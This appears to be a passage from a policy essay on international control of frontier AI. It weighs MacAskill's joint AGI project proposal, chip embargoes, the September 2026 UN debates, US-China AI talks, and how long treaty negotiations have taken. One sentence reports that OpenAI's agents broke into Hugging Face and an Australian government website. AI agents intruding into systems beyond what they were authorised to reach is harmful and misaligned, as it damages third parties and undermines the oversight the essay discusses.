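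The money gives the United States little reason to join. The eight other founders would pay about $170 billion towards a training run costing $1 trillion, and the American government could raise that from private investors who wouldn't ask for a say in how the system behaves. Chips matter more, but American companies already get most of them, so a guaranteed supply would mainly be insurance. Access to foreign talent is a better reason, though Washington has shown that it will take risks with foreign experts. Its order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's best models. Checks and balances would appeal more to Congress and the public than to a president they would restrain.

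How much these inducements matter depends on what American leaders expect. MacAskill thinks they are more likely to see AI as something like electricity than as the start of an intelligence explosion. Sharing costs then matters relatively more, but there is little reason to create an international monopoly. If leaders expect an explosion, they will accept much larger costs, and other countries' threats become more believable. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely in that case. But leaders would also see how much they could gain by winning alone, which could make them less willing to join.

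The threats range from closing markets to American AI and forbidding citizens to work on it, to building a rival "Airbus for AGI", to cyberattacks and war. MacAskill argues that these threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan requires little of the United States. A footnote in Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project* adds that this was also true of Intelsat.

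Intelsat's history gives that argument little support. According to Forethought's own account, the United States committed itself to a shared satellite system for its own reasons before consulting its partners, so the case doesn't show that weak threats work. The allies also have less reason to risk a quarrel over a small request.

MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse to let its partners switch off the data centres. He offers a milder alternative, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only those. The United States would find this easier to accept because its allies could no longer disable American chips, but the allies would be less protected for the same reason.

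He has become less sure that a joint project is desirable at all. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that companies will solve alignment for commercial reasons. Either would reduce the advantage of a coalition and raise the share that a leading country should demand.

### How much leverage the chip suppliers have

An embargo by the countries that supply the chip industry would work by lowering the United States' chance of winning alone. If it cut that chance from 70% to 55%, the United States would need only 46% to join, so the 52% on offer would be attractive.

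An embargo takes time to have that effect. Suppose American companies would otherwise double their computing power every year. After three months without new chips, they would have 16% less than planned, and after two years they would have 75% less. The threat is therefore strong only if AGI is still years away. MacAskill expects governments to consider such extreme measures mainly once they know AGI is close, when an embargo would have the least effect.

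The United States has leverage of its own. On November 16, 2026, it announced a rule requiring licences to ship advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from using the chips in other countries' data centres, but Washington could use the same power to withhold finished chips from an ally that withheld chipmaking machines. Washington's control over chip exports also weakens MacAskill's suggestion that democracies could buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in an international project.

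The suppliers would also have to act together. If the Netherlands imposed an embargo alone, Washington could concentrate its retaliation there. Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands rely on American military protection, and Taiwan, whose participation would matter most, relies on American help against China. MacAskill sensibly proposes that a small group of democracies form a coalition before approaching Washington. They could then offer long-term supply contracts in exchange for seats and guaranteed votes, well before anyone had to threaten an embargo.

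Military threats could also lead the United States to accept a smaller share. If it had a 70% chance of winning a race, and the danger of war raised the race's risk of catastrophe from 20% to 30%, it would just about accept 52%. But America's allies could hardly threaten to bomb its data centres. China could, but that would be a reason to offer a share to China, which the plan leaves out of the founding group.

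### What governments asked for in September 2026

Most governments now raise AI at the UN. Speakers mentioned it in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

The day before that debate opened, Finland and Norway launched their call for an international institution. The original text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), had 22 signatures at its launch. Leaders or ministers of 20 countries signed it, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland, as did the president of the European Commission. The signatories include Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, so support extends beyond rich democracies.

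Besides the institution, the signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. The text is not binding and sets no capability thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed it.

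Of the eight smaller founders in MacAskill's plan, Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands did, while Britain, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea did not. That is a reasonable start for a group that might bargain with Washington, but so far its members have asked to inspect frontier AI but not to own it.

On September 23 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the dangers of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency, argued that AI was making dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to get. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic came to ask for international rules. According to Xinhua, Sam Altman wanted common ways of measuring what models can do, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for warning one another about new threats. He also argued that companies shouldn't build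 a system without strong evidence that they can align and monitor it.

The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Dario Amodei told the Council that "no nation can manage this alone". He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also called for common testing standards, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Neither executive asked governments to take over the companies' models, and both would have a lot to lose if governments did.

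Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded by repeating Trump's rejection of "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". He accepted international dialogue, but only to share good practice and help each country build its own expertise. He had taken the same position at the Council a year earlier, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records. The American position on global institutions had not changed, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government website in the intervening year.

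China wanted more international cooperation but objected to the kind of club MacAskill has in mind. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly and criticised countries for forming cliques in technology, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He called AI a shared asset of humanity and urged countries to promote open-source development. A coalition that had to stop China from publishing model weights would be opposing a policy that China presents as help for poorer countries. Xinhua reported that Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls and governments to conduct any dialogue by consensus, which would give every participant a veto.

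### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have started to talk about AI. After Trump visited China in May 2026, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). In Washington that September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold the next round of the dialogue by November, according to the White House fact sheet cited in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

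The channel is meant for alerts. If an AI agent broke into Chinese infrastructure without orders, for example, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that this wasn't an American attack. That would help only if Beijing believed the message. The governments would also first have to agree on what to report. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could be more useful than the alerts in the long run, because two governments that measure danger the same way may reach similar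 estimates of it.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The new American chip rule took effect the same day, and China had threatened countermeasures. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump is able to approve the talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. By the calculation above, that confidence makes small agreements politically easier, but it also means the United States would expect to give up more in a large one.

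China also has its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and China and 28 other countries founded it a year later. More countries founded it than had signed the Finnish and Norwegian call when the call was launched, though joining an organisation that offers technology and training is different from accepting inspections. China could use the organisation to gather support if the United States and its allies create a project without China.

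Britain hopes to bring the two camps together. On November 30 the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact" covering human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency. The G20 is a promising place to start because the United States, China, Russia and India all belong to it, as do seven of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan. But it works by consensus and cannot enforce anything, so the compact will probably contain only what the United States and China already accept.

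UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for common safety baselines and a multilateral framework with independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). By early December, no government had publicly offered to place its best AI system under joint control. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed halt does not yet exist.

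### Smaller first steps

A standards body might be the easiest institution for the great powers to accept. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether that government's rules and enforcement met an agreed standard. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries and could deny those countries chips. Similarly, the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries that fail international aviation safety standards.

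This design partly addresses the American objection to a global regulator, because Congress would still write the rules for American companies. But the trade penalty would be hard to enforce against the United States. If the organisation refused to certify it, other countries would have to stop buying American AI, and few could manage that. The standard would therefore tend to match whatever the United States already did.

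MacAskill has proposed a one-month pause as a different first step. The United States would promise in advance to stop frontier development for that month once a panel of experts, guided by benchmarks, decided that an intelligence explosion was beginning. During the pause, it would hold a convention to draft treaties on AI and on the other problems the explosion would raise, such as new weapons and claims to resources in space. Any country that verifiably paused as well could send delegates.

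One objection is that the leading country has little reason to pause. MacAskill replies that pausing would make other countries less likely to steal its model weights, cut off its supplies or attack it. A country well ahead of its rivals would also lose little by pausing. A one-month pause would use up at most a sixth of a six-month lead, and none of it if the rivals paused too. If the United States led by only a few weeks, it would probably refuse.

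The timing would be difficult. If progress went from noticeable to overwhelming within weeks, the delegates would arrive too late. If the experts declared an explosion that did not happen, governments would take the next declaration less seriously. MacAskill expects that the United States would still make the final decisions, so the other delegates would have to rely on persuasion. The promise would still be worth having, because it would commit the US government to a meeting before it knew how strong its position would be.

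Middle powers could form a coalition without permission from either great power. Its members could agree on test standards, share inspectors, pool their purchases of computing power and decide what they would ask for in a joint project. They could begin with the countries that signed the September call and try to add Japan and South Korea, without which they would have little control over chips. The risk is that the United States would offer each member a separate deal, because a country with good access to American models would have less reason to stand by its partners.

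### Would they lead to joint control?

Governments have agreed to share control of strategic industries in some cases but not in others. In May 1950 France proposed putting French and German coal and steel production under a common authority, to make another war between them materially impossible. Six countries signed the resulting treaty within a year, and their organisation grew into the European Union. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, began as a modest substitute for the international ownership proposed in 1946, and in nearly seventy years it has not grown into anything like it.

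The coal and steel community was narrow, but from the start it had real authority over something its members valued. The atomic agency left ownership with governments, and once its inspections worked well enough for most countries, few people saw a reason to revive the larger plan. Most of the AI proposals of 2026 resemble the agency much more than the community.

The bargaining calculation shows why a good inspectorate could make joint control less attractive to governments. If common safety standards reduced the risk of catastrophe in a race from 20% to 10%, the government with a 60% chance of winning would need a 57% share of a coalition instead of 51%, because racing would be less dangerous. The lower risk would be good for the world, but the winner of the race would still control the most powerful system.

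Inspections could also make a coalition easier to form, because members could check that the others were keeping their promises. If inspections raised a government's confidence of receiving its share from 80% to 95%, the share it needed to join would fall from 63% to 60%, even though the race would also be safer. Standards that only make each country's own project safer tend to replace joint control, but shared inspectors, common tests and jointly owned data centres also prepare for it, because a coalition would need them.

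Governments don't have to choose now between a standards agreement and joint control. If an intelligence explosion later made joint control urgent, it would help to have inspectors who already know the sites and officials who have negotiated with one another. Governments could prepare for this by making any standards agreement require a review once models reach a stated level of ability in AI research.

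### How long the negotiations would take

International organisations usually take years to set up, even when the founders broadly agree.

| Agreement | From | To | Time taken | Finishing date if talks began in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, temporary terms | August 1962 | August 1964 | 2 years | January 2029 |
| European Coal and Steel Community | May 1950 | July 1952 | 2 years 2 months | March 2029 |
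| UN Charter | Early 1942 | June 1945 (signed) | About 3½ years | Mid-2030 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months | August 2030 |
| Intelsat, permanent terms | February 1969 | February 1973 | 4 years | January 2031 |
| CERN | December 1949 | September 1954 (convention in force) | 4 years 9 months | October 2031 |
| START I | 1982 | 1991 (signed) | 9 years | 2036 |

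START I is the closest parallel to an agreement between the United States and China, because it required two armed rivals to limit their most important weapons. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes the nine years of START I talks as intermittent, so continuous talks might have been quicker. Most of the faster agreements were between countries that were already friendly.

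Forecasts for AI vary too much to show whether there is enough time to negotiate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within about two years and the leading experts in every field by 2030. On that timetable, even talks as fast as Intelsat's would finish only around the time AI could take over AI research. The researcher Ege Erdil, debating on Patel's podcast the same month, gave 2040 as a median date for full automation, which would leave time for talks as long as any in the table. But he also saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029.

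Governments can save time by drafting an agreement before they need it. Van der Merwe and Hadshar trace the UN Charter back to work that began in the US State Department in 1939 and resumed in earnest in early 1942. A subcommittee met 45 times in nine months, and by the end of 1943 its draft already contained the council with great-power vetoes, the assembly of all members and the court. The San Francisco conference of 1945 then needed only two months, because the great powers had settled most of the text beforehand. A coalition on AI could similarly prepare its voting rules, inspection procedures and supply contracts while its members still disagreed about whether to use them.

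For the United States to join, a treaty on superintelligence would need the votes of 67 of 100 senators, so it would have to win support in both parties. President Woodrow Wilson helped to design the League of Nations after the First World War but couldn't get two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. Franklin Roosevelt learned from this and brought Republicans into the planning of the UN early, and in 1943 both houses of Congress passed resolutions supporting an international organisation. The State Department then ran a publicity campaign, and the share of Americans who had heard of the draft plan rose from 43% in December 1944 to 60% in March 1945. A president who negotiated a superintelligence treaty in secret to save time could lose it in the Senate.
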